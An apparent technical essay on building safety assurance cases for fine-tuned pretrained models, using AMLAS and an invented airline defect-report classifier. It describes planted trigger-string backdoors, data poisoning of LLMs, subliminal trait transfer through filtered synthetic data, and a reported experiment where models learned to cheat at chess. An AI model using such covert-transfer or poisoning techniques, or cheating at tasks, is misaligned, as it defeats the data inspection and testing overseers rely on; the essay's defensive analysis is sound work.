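# Fine-tuning data as the basis of an assurance argument for a pretrained model

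## Assurance from training data, and what an integrator cannot see

Safety assurance means showing, before people rely on a system, that it is safe enough to use. In aviation, rail and nuclear power, the developer often does this with an assurance case, which many industries call a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Such a case is harder to write for a machine learning model, because the model learns its behaviour from examples and no programmer writes that behaviour down. Safety engineers have therefore made the examples part of the argument. If the developer can show that the training data were right for the job, there is some reason to expect that the model will be too.

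Many companies, however, do not train their models from scratch. They take a model that another organisation has pretrained, meaning trained on a very large, general collection of data, and fine-tune it, meaning train it further on a smaller collection of their own. Most commercial deployments of machine learning now work this way, according to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator. The provider is the organisation that pretrains the model and supplies it to others. The integrator adapts the model, builds it into a product and must argue that the product is safe. The base model is the model as the integrator receives it. An integrator knows its own fine-tuning data well but has usually never seen the provider's pretraining data. The question is whether good fine-tuning data can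 make up for not having seen the pretraining data.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as that a detector finds stop signs often enough for a particular car. Evidence establishes a fact, as a set of test results does. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually by breaking a large claim into smaller ones until a piece of evidence can settle each one.

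A case also contains assumptions, which its writers should state openly. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stop-sign detector. The top claim is that the detector satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment, on the assumption that an earlier analysis of the whole vehicle identified the right requirements. If that assumption is false, even perfect test results are not enough to support the claim. A case also depends on its setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context", so a case for British roads gives little support for using the same detector in Norway.

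### Why the data stand in for a specification

For conventional software, much of the evidence comes from tracing. Engineers write down what the program must do, derive a design from that and code from the design, and check each step against the one before. A fault has a location, and an engineer who corrects it can usually tell which other functions the fix affects.

A learned component has no such trail. Adelard explain that anyone who could state the correct output for every possible input could probably build the function without machine learning. The engineers instead have a high-level requirement, such as "identify humans within an image", and a large set of images in which people have marked the humans. The marked images determine everything the requirement leaves open, including whether a reflection or a figure on a billboard counts as a human. In that sense the training data are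 the specification, though an imperfect one, because the designer's understanding of the requirement can differ from the content of the images without anybody noticing.

Testing alone does not provide enough assurance. Any test set covers only a tiny fraction of possible images, and models can fail on inputs far from any boundary where a tester would think to look. Correcting one error means changing the data or the training, which can alter the model's behaviour on every other input. Evidence about how the developers chose and checked the data therefore has to provide assurance that, in ordinary software, would come from design documents and code reviews.

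Fine-tuning data cannot support the whole assurance argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes data as encoding the requirements, but also states that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet them. The data have to be good enough to make a satisfactory model possible, and separate evidence is needed to show whether training produced one.

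### The data stage of AMLAS

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building an assurance case for a machine-learning component. It has six stages: setting the scope, deriving safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. The data stage takes the model's safety requirements as its input. In Paterson and colleagues' invented stop-sign example, the detector must correctly detect any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of video frames once the sign is within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames. The engineers translate these requirements into a minimum score on a standard measure of detection quality, which the detector must reach across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

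The stage begins with data requirements, the stated conditions that the training and test data must meet. AMLAS has four kinds.

Relevance is how well the data represent the operating domain (the conditions and inputs the system is meant for) and the equipment in it. For the detector, images must resemble those from the car's camera, and every sign in them must be one found on UK roads.

Completeness is the extent to which the data cover the features of the operating domain that matter, for every class of object. The example requires samples of each viable combination of weather, lighting and the other listed conditions. Multiplying the number of levels for each condition gives 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. A similar exercise in the 2021 guidance uses 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations.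 A systematic check might find that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot achieve full completeness. They want the developer to identify the gaps and explain why they do not matter.

Accuracy concerns errors introduced when people gather, process and label the data. For example, each box a labeller draws must contain the whole stop sign, even where a branch hides part of it.

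Balance concerns how many samples each class has. The example requires the same number of samples of each sign in the Highway Code. Balance can also apply to other features. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure whose training data came 93.6% from men, although doctors would also use it for women.

The developers also write a justification of why data that met these requirements would be sufficient to produce a safe model. They then generate three data sets. They train on the development data and compare candidate models on the internal test data. The verification data serve only to judge the finished model. The people who collect them keep them from the developers, who could otherwise fit the model to those cases without fixing the general weakness. Verification data should lean towards hard but realistic conditions, such as fog in low light with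 the sign partly hidden, and need not be balanced or complete. A log records how the team collected, processed and supplemented each set, and why.

The team then validates the data by checking them against the requirements. In the stop-sign example, the data fail in several places. The images came from a different camera, which the engineers accept because its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. They were also taken in Germany, so someone has to find and remove signs that British roads do not have. The team merges certain rare wildlife warnings into one class, discards some of the speed-limit signs because they were too common, and adds synthetic images to make up for too little heavy rain. Finally, the team assembles the data argument that the requirements are sufficient and that the data meet them, criterion by criterion, with the validation results as evidence.

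Nearly all of those repairs required having the data. Without it, nobody can remove German signs or count the images that show heavy rain.

Paterson and colleagues note that AMLAS is primarily for traditional components, such as neural networks that classify images, and not for generative models such as large language models. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, likewise treat it as a method for models built for one purpose and give general-purpose models a separate argument. Even so, the stop-sign example contains a small case of the integrator's problem. To save effort, its engineers may start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck. They reason that driving scenes have similar features in both vehicles, so the old weights (the numbers that training adjusts) should be close to the ones they need. A reviewer can assess that similarity, since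 a truck's camera and a car's camera record the same roads. The reviewer has much less basis for judging similarity when the starting point is a model pretrained on a large part of the public internet.

### Pretraining and the ways to fine-tune

Pretraining a language model means repeatedly adjusting its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word fragment from the preceding text. The collection of training text can be enormous because nobody has to label it. Vision models often learn from images with labels or captions. Both kinds of model develop internal representations that are useful for many tasks their makers did not have in mind.

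A provider rarely ships a language model in that state. In post-training, the provider trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, then rewards it for outputs that human raters or automatic checks score highly. The base model that reaches an integrator has therefore often been through several rounds of training with different data and aims. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) treats dataset curation, pretraining, fine-tuning, release and alignment as separate stages in a supply chain.

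The integrator can then choose among several methods, which differ mainly in how much of the base model they alter.

The lightest form of fine-tuning freezes the base model and trains a new output layer on top. For an input *x*, the base model computes a list of numbers *h*(*x*), its internal description of the input, and the new layer turns that list into the answer the product needs, *Wh*(*x*) + *b*. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*. If the base model computes the same *h*(*x*) for two different inputs, any output layer will give both the same answer, however good the fine-tuning data.

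Full fine-tuning starts from the provider's weights and adjusts all of them to reduce the error on the integrator's data, usually in small steps and for a short time compared with pretraining. The integrator could in principle overwrite anything, but in practice the final weights tend to stay close to their starting values.

Low-rank adapters are a compromise in which the integrator leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds a correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes *Wx* + *BAx*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it has about 16.8 million entries, whereas an adapter of rank 8 (the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*) has 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. The integrator's product still contains the original weights, so removing the adapter restores the base model.

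Two other methods use different kinds of data. In continued pretraining, the integrator keeps training the model to predict the next fragment of text, using text from its own field, such as maintenance manuals or clinical notes. This text is also fine-tuning data, but the AMLAS criteria don't fit it well because it has no labels to check for accuracy and no classes to balance. In preference training, people or another model compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The integrator then adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of response more likely, commonly with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. These data rank responses, and may not include the correct output.

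An integrator may combine several of these. Each starts from weights that the provider's data shaped.

### What the integrator receives

If a provider releases the weights, the integrator can run the model on its own machines, keep one version fixed and use any of the methods above. Other providers offer only an interface through which the integrator sends inputs and receives outputs. If such a provider allows fine-tuning, the integrator uploads its data, and the provider trains the model and keeps it. Lee and colleagues point out that the provider may also update the model outside the control of the system's owner, so that the model in service is no longer the one the assurance case describes.

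Either comes with documentation, typically a model card, which briefly describes the model's intended uses, its known limits, its scores on public tests and, in general terms, its training data. A phrase such as "publicly available web data" is common. European rules add some disclosure duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories to the EU's code of practice undertake to share documentation with companies that build on their models, though most open-source models are exempt.

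Set against the AMLAS data stage, this leaves the integrator in very different positions with regard to the two bodies of data.

| AMLAS item | For the fine-tuning data | For the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirements and their justification | Can write them before collecting anything | Can write them only afterwards, for data that the provider chose for other ends |
| Development data | Holds them | Does not hold them |
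| Internal test data and results | Holds them | Sees summary scores at most |
| Log of collection and processing | Keeps it | Rarely sees it |
| Validation results | Can produce them | Cannot produce them |
| Verification data | Can collect them for the finished model | Cannot show that they were absent from pretraining |
| Data argument | Can assemble it | Cannot complete it |

The integrator controls the verification data, which test the whole model, including the pretrained base. But their value depends on the model not having been trained on them. An integrator that draws test cases from public documents or images cannot rule out that the provider trained on the same ones, in which case a good score may partly reflect memorization. Using freshly collected or private data reduces this problem.

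Access to the pretraining data would help only partly. A few research groups publish theirs with the model weights, and an integrator could search it for gaps and unwanted material. But the integrator could not check the accuracy of trillions of words by having trained staff review a sample of labels, because the text has no labels. Nobody selected the text with the integrator's safety requirements in mind, either.

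Other branches of engineering use modular assurance cases as the standard way to handle parts that the buyer did not make. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, a 2022 paper from the ExamAI project, describes how the supplier of a component argues for its safety properties and the manufacturer builds its own case on top, checking that the assumptions on each side match. Such a case from the provider of a base model would fill much of the right-hand column. Providers tend to argue instead about what McDermid and colleagues call upstream safety, such as whether the model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. The integrator needs an argument about downstream safety, meaning behaviour in one particular setting, and a provider that sells to thousands of customers does not know the setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) similarly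 argue in *What's Your Context* that the development of closed general-purpose models used in safety-critical systems can be too complex for assurance methods designed around a specific context.

Adelard think that fine-tuning a pretrained model may be justifiable in many applications, especially lower-hazard ones, where the gain in performance outweighs the risk and training a model from scratch would take disproportionate effort. But they warn that missing provenance leaves room for accidental or malicious backdoors, which make a model misbehave under specific circumstances. They also make it a condition that enough detail about the training data is available to show that the data are relevant to the application. A model card that only mentions public web data does not meet this condition. An integrator with only such a model card can still try to base the data argument on the fine-tuning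 data alone, and whether this is justified depends on four premises.

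## The argument from fine-tuning data and its four premises

Suppose an airline's maintenance department wants a model to read its defect reports. Pilots and mechanics write these as free text, full of abbreviations and part numbers, about anything from a fuel smell near a wheel bay to a flickering cabin light. The department fine-tunes another company's pretrained language model on 24,000 past reports. Its engineers selected the reports, removed duplicates and checked the labels. Nobody in the department has seen the pretraining data.

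The department builds two versions of this invented system. Version A picks one of four urgency classes for each report: repair before the next flight, repair within three days, repair at the next scheduled check, or keep under observation. Version B writes free-text advice to the mechanic. Its training examples are the same 24,000 reports, each paired with the advice an engineer gave at the time.

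Hawkins and colleagues discuss a case much like version A, in which a model sorts eye patients into urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation. Some of its mistakes are more serious than others, so it helps to count each kind separately and compare the counts with those of human specialists. In one comparison, the model classified 13 urgent cases as routine, while a specialist did so with 20. The department can count mistakes this way for version A but not for version B, because there is no fixed list of the wrong things a model might write.

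For either version, the department would like to argue as follows:

1. The fine-tuning data meet the data requirements.
2. Those data determine how the model behaves on its intended task.
3. Fine-tuning has removed whatever else pretraining left in the model, or what remains cannot become active in use.
4. Fine-tuning does not change the model's behaviour elsewhere in harmful ways.

Therefore the department can assure the model from the fine-tuning data, as if it had trained the model on those data alone.

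The conclusion is only that the unseen pretraining data leave the department's assurance case with no more gaps than that of a developer who trained a model from scratch. The department would still have to test the finished model, as any developer must.

### How each premise can fail alone

In each of the following cases one premise is false and the other three are true.

One of the airline's maintenance bases routinely logged slow hydraulic leaks as jobs for the next scheduled check, and the engineers who reviewed the labels missed this. The data therefore fail the accuracy requirement, and version A learns to give dangerous leaks a low urgency. A model trained from scratch on the same reports would have made the same mistake, so an integrator that establishes only the first premise has done what any developer must do and has not yet dealt with the base model.

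Even if all the labels are correct, the fine-tuning data may not determine how the model behaves on the intended task. Suppose the department freezes the base model and trains only a new output layer, and the base model computes the same internal description for "crack within limits" and "crack not within limits". The fine-tuned model then has to put both in the same class, even though the 24,000 reports include hundreds of correctly labelled examples of each. A different base model might distinguish them. Adjusting all the weights would loosen this constraint, but where the reports are compatible with two readings of a phrase, pretraining may still determine which one the model adopts.

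The third premise concerns behaviour that ordinary reports never trigger. Suppose somebody planted text in the pretraining data so that the model associates a rare string of characters with reassuring answers. None of the 24,000 reports contains the string, so no example trained the model against the association. Version A classifies ordinary reports correctly but puts any report containing the string in the lowest class. Version B can go wrong without an attacker. Its base model may have been trained on maintenance manuals for many types of aircraft, and an unusual report could lead it to give advice that is correct for a different type. Fine-tuning may not have removed the planted association or the material about other aircraft. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites an argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" over capabilities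 that remain in the model.

The word "or" in this premise helps version A much more than version B. Version A may also retain knowledge of other aircraft, but it can only output one of four classes, so it cannot pass on a procedure from the wrong manual. That knowledge could still affect which class it picks. Anything version B can write might reach the mechanic.

The last premise could fail even if the base model had no faults to pass on. Suppose the base model admitted when it didn't know an answer and suggested asking a specialist. The engineers' advice in the fine-tuning data is short and confident, because the engineers knew the answers. After fine-tuning, version B gives good advice on defects but answers other questions with the same confidence. A mechanic asks it how to clean up a spilled chemical and gets a wrong instruction with no warning. Every training example was correct, but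 training on them made the model's answers to other questions worse. The department could reply that chemical spills are outside the operating domain, but it would then need to show that something prevents mechanics from asking about them, which is difficult with a text box that accepts any question.

This kind of harm can also come with the base model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats the loss of safety in fine-tuned models as a supply-chain risk, because organisations can download these models from public hubs and reuse them without repeating the original safety training. The department's "provider" may therefore be an earlier integrator that had already fine-tuned the model.

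### What a fine-tuned model depends on

A model trained from scratch is a function of its data and of the developer's choices:

*M* = Train(*D*, *c*)

Here *D* is the training data, and *c* covers the architecture, the training objective, the settings and the random starting weights. A fine-tuned model has a further input:

*M* = Tune(*D*, *B*, *c*), where *B* = Train(*P*, *k*)

*D* is now the fine-tuning data and *B* is the base model, which depends on the pretraining data *P* and the provider's choices *k*. (This notation omits the several rounds of training that providers usually run.) The integrator controls *D* and *c* and receives *B*, but usually sees little of *P* or *k*.

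The choices in *c* can matter a great deal. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which proposes a way to structure safety cases that builds on AMLAS, describes a model that recommended doses of a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. The model proposed sudden large dose changes in 35% of cases, while clinicians treating the same patients had made them in 3%. The developers changed the training objective and the model's input features, retrained it, and reduced the figure to 8%. So data do not determine the behaviour of a model trained from scratch either. But those developers could inspect and change the cause of the problem, whereas an integrator can only try to compensate for a cause that lies in *P* or *k*.

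In these terms, the argument from fine-tuning data amounts to the claim that replacing *B* with any other base model the department might plausibly have received would not make the finished product less safe. Some evidence about safety training counts against treating *D* separately from *B*. *DataShield* (2026) warns that a fine-tuning example rated low-risk for one model may still weaken the safety of another. According to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), guardrails last longer when the fine-tuning data are less similar to the data the provider used for safety training. An integrator cannot make that comparison without the provider's safety-training data.

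The argument also has an internal tension. If the base model made no difference, the department could start from random weights and avoid the problem. It uses a base model because 24,000 reports are far too few to teach a model English. The defender therefore has to say that the base model contributes competence and nothing that a safety reviewer would want to examine. The two are hard to separate. A model may usefully learn from general text that a smell of fuel is serious, but it may also learn from the same sort of text that a flickering light is trivial, which is sometimes false on an aircraft.

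### A strong claim and a weak one

The conclusion above is the strong claim that, with respect to data, fine-tuning data can do everything for a fine-tuned model that training data do for a model trained from scratch. The weak claim is that good fine-tuning data are one piece of evidence among several. The others might include tests of the finished model, separate tests of the base model, documents from the provider, limits on what the model can output, and human checks.

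The BIG argument accommodates both claims. One of its modules is for a model with a specific purpose, and it follows AMLAS and includes the claims about data. Another is for a general-purpose model and covers dangerous capabilities. An optional link connects the two modules, because purpose-specific models often build on general-purpose ones. A department relying on the strong claim would complete the purpose-specific module and omit the link, while a department relying on the weak claim would have to provide the link or explain what replaces it.

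Part of the explanation can come from the surrounding system. The BIG argument describes a monitor that stops an AI component from sending unexpectedly large changes of direction to a drone's propellers, and notes that such a design may reduce what the case has to prove about the model. The maintenance department could add a simple rule that sends every report mentioning smoke or fuel to an engineer, whatever class version A assigns.

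Doubt about the premises also affects the two claims differently. The strong argument needs all four premises. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each and treats them as independent, their confidence that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The premises are probably not independent, since three of them concern the same unseen base model. Without assuming independence, the figure could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. These numbers are illustrative, but a reviewer can be comfortable with each premise and still have less confidence in the conclusion than most people would require for releasing aircraft.

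Under the weak claim, doubt about one premise reduces the support that the fine-tuning data provide but does not weaken the other evidence. But the department has to obtain that other evidence and check that its sources of evidence do not all miss the same problems. For instance, if the verification reports come from the same archive as the fine-tuning reports, a trigger string absent from one set is likely to be absent from both.

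### Why people find the argument attractive

The most practical reason is that the integrator already has the evidence, while the department may be unable to get comparable evidence about pretraining at any price it could pay.

Fine-tuning also has a visible effect, since the base model had not learned the department's four classes and the fine-tuned model uses them reliably. The reports may have done little more than attach four labels to distinctions the model could already make, but the visible change makes it natural to credit them with all of the resulting behaviour.

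Developers use data of this kind as safety evidence. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), on a tool-using model from the company Writer, has a section on "data-level safety". The post-training examples are synthetic, so the text the model learns to produce contains no scraped personal data or customer content. The developers can trace each example to its source task and the models that generated it, and three sets of checks remove poor examples, including ones in which the model loops or drifts off its task. These facts are useful evidence about what the model learned in post-training, but not about what it had learned earlier, because a filter on new examples does not act on behaviour already in the weights.

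Engineers are also used to reusing components. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) compares transfer learning, in which a model trained for one domain becomes the starting point for another, to reusing software components. It suggests that assurance evidence might carry over if its assumptions hold in the new domain, but notes that faults can carry over too and that a complex model's training is rarely easy to reproduce. The analogy works better for a supplier's component with a known specification than for a base model without one.

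Some companies may not have noticed that there is an argument to make. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, reports in *transfer learning in medical devices* that it has seen manufacturers use pretrained models without addressing the fact, and sometimes without validating them. St John Lynch and colleagues, also writing about medical devices, raise two questions such manufacturers would have to face: how much fine-tuning is enough, and what the supplier should disclose.

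### The objection from automated vehicles

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) reject another option for an integrator that doubts the strong claim, which is to validate the base model first and then fine-tune it. Their survey of research, standards and regulation, *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, discusses backbones, which are general pretrained models that engineers adapt for one job. A system that predicts where other road users will go might use one backbone to process a map and another to process each road user's past movements. Ullrich and colleagues judge it "impractical and insufficient" to validate each backbone separately and then fine-tune it. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the behaviour, which makes the earlier proofs obsolete. *Transfer Assurance*, from the University of York, similarly argues that retraining a model already in service produces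 a new model, and that even small changes in the data can have unpredictable effects.

This is an objection to relying on a validated base model, whereas the maintenance department wants to rely on validated fine-tuning data. The department might quote Ullrich and colleagues, who conclude that assurance based on data is mandatory. But Ullrich and colleagues also want new proofs for the finished system, and their position is much closer to the weak claim because these proofs must take account of the data the system receives in operation as well as the data used to develop it.

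Fine-tuning can invalidate the provider's validation without removing the base model's faults, so "respecifies" does not mean that fine-tuning creates the behaviour from scratch. If it did, the faults would go too, and the strong claim would be nearly right. A proof about one exact set of weights no longer applies once any of them changes, but a fault can survive changes to most of them. For example, if the department used a low-rank adapter, the provider's test results would no longer describe the product, even though it would still contain all the original weights.

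## Whether the fine-tuning data can be shown to be adequate

The first premise concerns the only data the department controls, so it should be the easiest to establish. The department can gather useful evidence on all four AMLAS criteria for version A, which picks one of four urgency classes. But version B writes advice, which makes balance and completeness hard even to define.

### Relevance, accuracy and balance

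The reports are relevant if they resemble the ones the model will receive in service. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for certifying machine learning, explains that this assumes the training data and the data in the final application come from the same unchanging real-world process. But an airline changes all the time, as it buys new aircraft, redesigns forms or hires mechanics who write differently. The department can compare its archive with the latest few months of reports by aircraft type, length, vocabulary and the share of each urgency class. If the airline has retired an aircraft type, the engineers can remove the reports about it or explain why they do no harm.

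Accuracy mostly concerns the labels, and Paterson and colleagues consider it particularly hard to specify when labelling requires judgement, as it does for urgency. Two engineers could label the same sample independently, and their rate of disagreement would indicate how precise any label can be. If reviewers check 300 random reports and find no mistakes, the department can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its labels are wrong. But 1% of 24,000 reports is 240, and those could all be of one kind, such as the slow hydraulic leaks that one maintenance base underrated. A separate sample from each base would be much more likely to reveal such a pattern.

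A requirement for balance can specify enough examples of each class instead of equal numbers, since Paterson and colleagues recognise that the examples most important for safety are often the hardest to obtain. Suppose that 2% of the reports, or 480, belong to the most urgent class, "repair before the next flight". The department can test whether 480 is enough by training on 120, 240 and then all 480. If the model still misses noticeably fewer urgent defects with each increase, it needs more examples. The team might also copy urgent reports to increase their share, but it must set aside the test data first. Otherwise copies of the same report can end up in both the training and test data, a pitfall that Winter and colleagues include in their guidance.

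### Completeness and the 240 combinations

To check whether the data are complete, the engineers list the features that matter. Suppose they choose 12 aircraft systems, 5 flight phases and 4 reporting styles, such as pilots' shorthand and text copied from an automatic fault message. There are then 12 × 5 × 4 = 240 combinations, so 24,000 reports would average 100 per combination, which seems like enough.

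Real counts are uneven, however. Cabin defects in cruise are common, and fuel defects during take-off are rare. If a quarter of the combinations account for 80% of the reports, the numbers look like this:

| | Combinations | Reports | Average per combination | Average in the most urgent class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 60 | 19,200 | 320 | 6.4 |
| Rare | 180 | 4,800 | 27 | 0.5 |

If urgent reports are spread at random among the rest, about 106 of the 180 rare combinations contain none, so for those the department has no example of a defect that should ground the aircraft.

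The department could reply that the model does not need an example of every case. A model that has learned that a fuel smell is urgent in cruise will probably treat it as urgent in the climb. This is reasonable, but it depends on how the base model represents the two reports, which is the subject of the second premise. The department could also argue for a weaker requirement. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of features, and there are only 128 pairs here (60 of system and phase, 48 of system and style, and 20 of phase and style). The reports may well cover them all, but a model can still fail on a particular combination of three features.

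The list of features may also be too short. Adding six aircraft types would raise the number of combinations to 1,440 and reduce the average to fewer than 17 reports per combination. Paterson and colleagues note the same growth in open-world settings. Even a much longer list would omit anything the engineers had not thought of, such as a collision with a drone or one report that describes two defects. "Crack within limits" and "crack not within limits" have the same system, phase and style, so counting combinations cannot show whether the data contain enough of both.

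The department can at least estimate how often such surprises will occur. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method that estimates the chance that the next item will be of a new kind. The estimate is the share of items so far that are the only one of their kind. If reviewers find that 120 of the 24,000 reports are the only one of their kind, about 0.5% of future reports will be of a kind that the data do not contain, or one every five days at 40 reports a day. For version A, a justified claim of completeness would therefore include the counts, the known gaps, this estimate and a plan for reports that do not fit.

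### Why completeness is harder for version B

Version B accepts any question and can write anything in reply. A mechanic may also ask a follow-up question, whose meaning depends on what the model has just written. If each message is one of 240 kinds, two messages can be combined in 57,600 ways, more than twice the number of reports. The training examples contain no follow-up questions, since each pairs one report with one piece of advice.

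The outputs are also a problem because they have no classes to balance, and 100 pieces of advice about one combination may describe dozens of different repairs. The department could instead count examples of each maintenance task. With 2,400 tasks, there would be an average of ten examples each, and that still would not cover the cases in which the right answer is to stop and call a specialist.

Accuracy becomes harder to judge too. Several answers to the same report may be correct, and a reviewer has to look for omissions as well as mistakes. Some of the original advice will also have depended on a phone call or on looking at the aircraft. An engineer who wrote "replace the left seal" may have known which seal was leaking even though the report did not specify it. The advice was correct, but training on many such pairs can teach a model to supply details that its input does not contain.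 Reviewers would have to check that each answer follows from the report as well as that it was right at the time.

The department can reduce the problem by restricting what mechanics may ask and what the model may answer. Without such limits, the department can describe what version B's data contain but has no good way to show that the data are complete.

### Synthetic reports and subliminal learning

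A language model could write reports to fill the rare combinations, much as the stop-sign engineers added synthetic images of heavy rain. The department's engineers can read every synthetic report and correct its label, but experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a model can pick up traits from text even when a careful reader finds nothing wrong with it.

Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining replies, without the instruction about owls. Afterwards the student named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before.

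The effect can be large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher instructed to love cats. A student fine-tuned with the smallest possible low-rank adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for full fine-tuning on the same lists. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded that the effect was a fragile product of such adapters, but they had used one learning rate (the size of the training steps) for adapters of every size. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each size. They also found that full fine-tuning passed on the preference strongly with 500,000 lists.

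Most of the experiments concern harmless preferences, such as a love of cats. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested traits that matter more. In the experiment closest to the department's situation, they trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions, and filtered out anything related to counting or spelling. Training on the remaining answers raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 44%, and to 60% when they limited the adapters to certain layers in both models. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions stayed at 27%. In another experiment, students trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. The chess students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word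 fragment. An integrator that buys finished text does not have those probabilities, so the letter-counting result is the better guide for the department.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. For each prompt, they compared the model's internal activations with and without the instruction to love an animal. The average difference is a vector, and adding it to the activations has much the same effect as the instruction. It also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. When a student learns to reproduce those changes, it acquires a similar shift in its own activations, and with it the preference. Resetting the student's activations along the vector's direction removed more than half of the preference. Because different models represent concepts differently, the same shift in number choices need not correspond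 to a love of owls in another model.

This fits the condition that the two models share a starting point. In the original experiments, the preference passed between copies of one base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the condition is not absolute. They worked mainly with small models and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student had the same base model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the base models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points. When students learned directly from the teacher's probabilities, a shared base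 model did not consistently strengthen the transfer.

For synthetic reports, the department should prefer a generator from a different model family. This may take some effort, since the most convenient generator is often a larger model from the same provider. The department should also test the generator for unwanted tendencies and record which model and instructions produced each report. Writer already keeps such records.

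Tests of the finished model also help, but they can miss subliminal learning. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found that students named a cat as an animal they love in 42% of answers when the teacher loved cats and in 39% when it hated them, against 8% for the original model. The students had picked up the teacher's topic but not its attitude. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can also acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for wolves appeared in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without it. A tester who looked for one trait, or used a different prompt from the one in service, could therefore find nothing.

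These results also complicate the AMLAS data argument, in which engineers validate the data against the data requirements before training, as if adequacy depended only on the data. Feng and colleagues got 3% or 87% from identical data, and they recommend that auditors of synthetic data consider how others will use it. If the department validated its synthetic reports for full fine-tuning and later switched to a small adapter, it would have to test again.

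None of these experiments tested whether synthetic defect reports can pass on a tendency to understate urgency. Inspection also works better on some data than on bare numbers. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a biased teacher passed on its preference through filtered answers to ordinary instructions. They note that later work found subtle traces in those answers, which people and models can often identify by reading them. The 24,000 reports that pilots and mechanics wrote did not come from a teacher model, so the concern applies only to the synthetic additions.

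### Corrupted examples and records of training

Reports written by people can still contain deliberate corruption. Requiring 99% of labels to be correct is reasonable for honest mistakes, which tend not to favor any one outcome, but someone who alters records on purpose can make every alteration favor the same one.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of corrupted fine-tuning examples mattered much more than their share of the data. This held as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the models still behaved normally on ordinary inputs. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean data made things worse. In one experiment, the corrupted examples had no effect on their own, but after the researchers added clean examples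 of the same kind, the unwanted behaviour appeared in 72% of responses to inputs with a particular feature. Checking each batch of data separately could miss such a problem.

Random inspection gives limited protection against corrupt reports. If 50 of the 24,000 reports are corrupt, a random sample of 300 has about a 53% chance of containing none of them. The department would have to check about 1,400 reports for a 95% chance of drawing at least one corrupt report, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it as corrupt.

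A better defence is to control who can change the data. The department can keep a provenance record that identifies who wrote, labelled and edited each report, and when. It can also compute a cryptographic hash of each approved version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Such records make tampering after approval easy to detect and narrow the search for a culprit. They do not reveal that an authorised engineer chose a wrong label on purpose, so labels that matter most need a second person's approval. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often obtain fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though the practical feasibility of this is less well studied. The airline's own reports carry less of that risk than purchased data. (Corruption of the pretraining data is a different problem, since the department has no records of them to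 check.)

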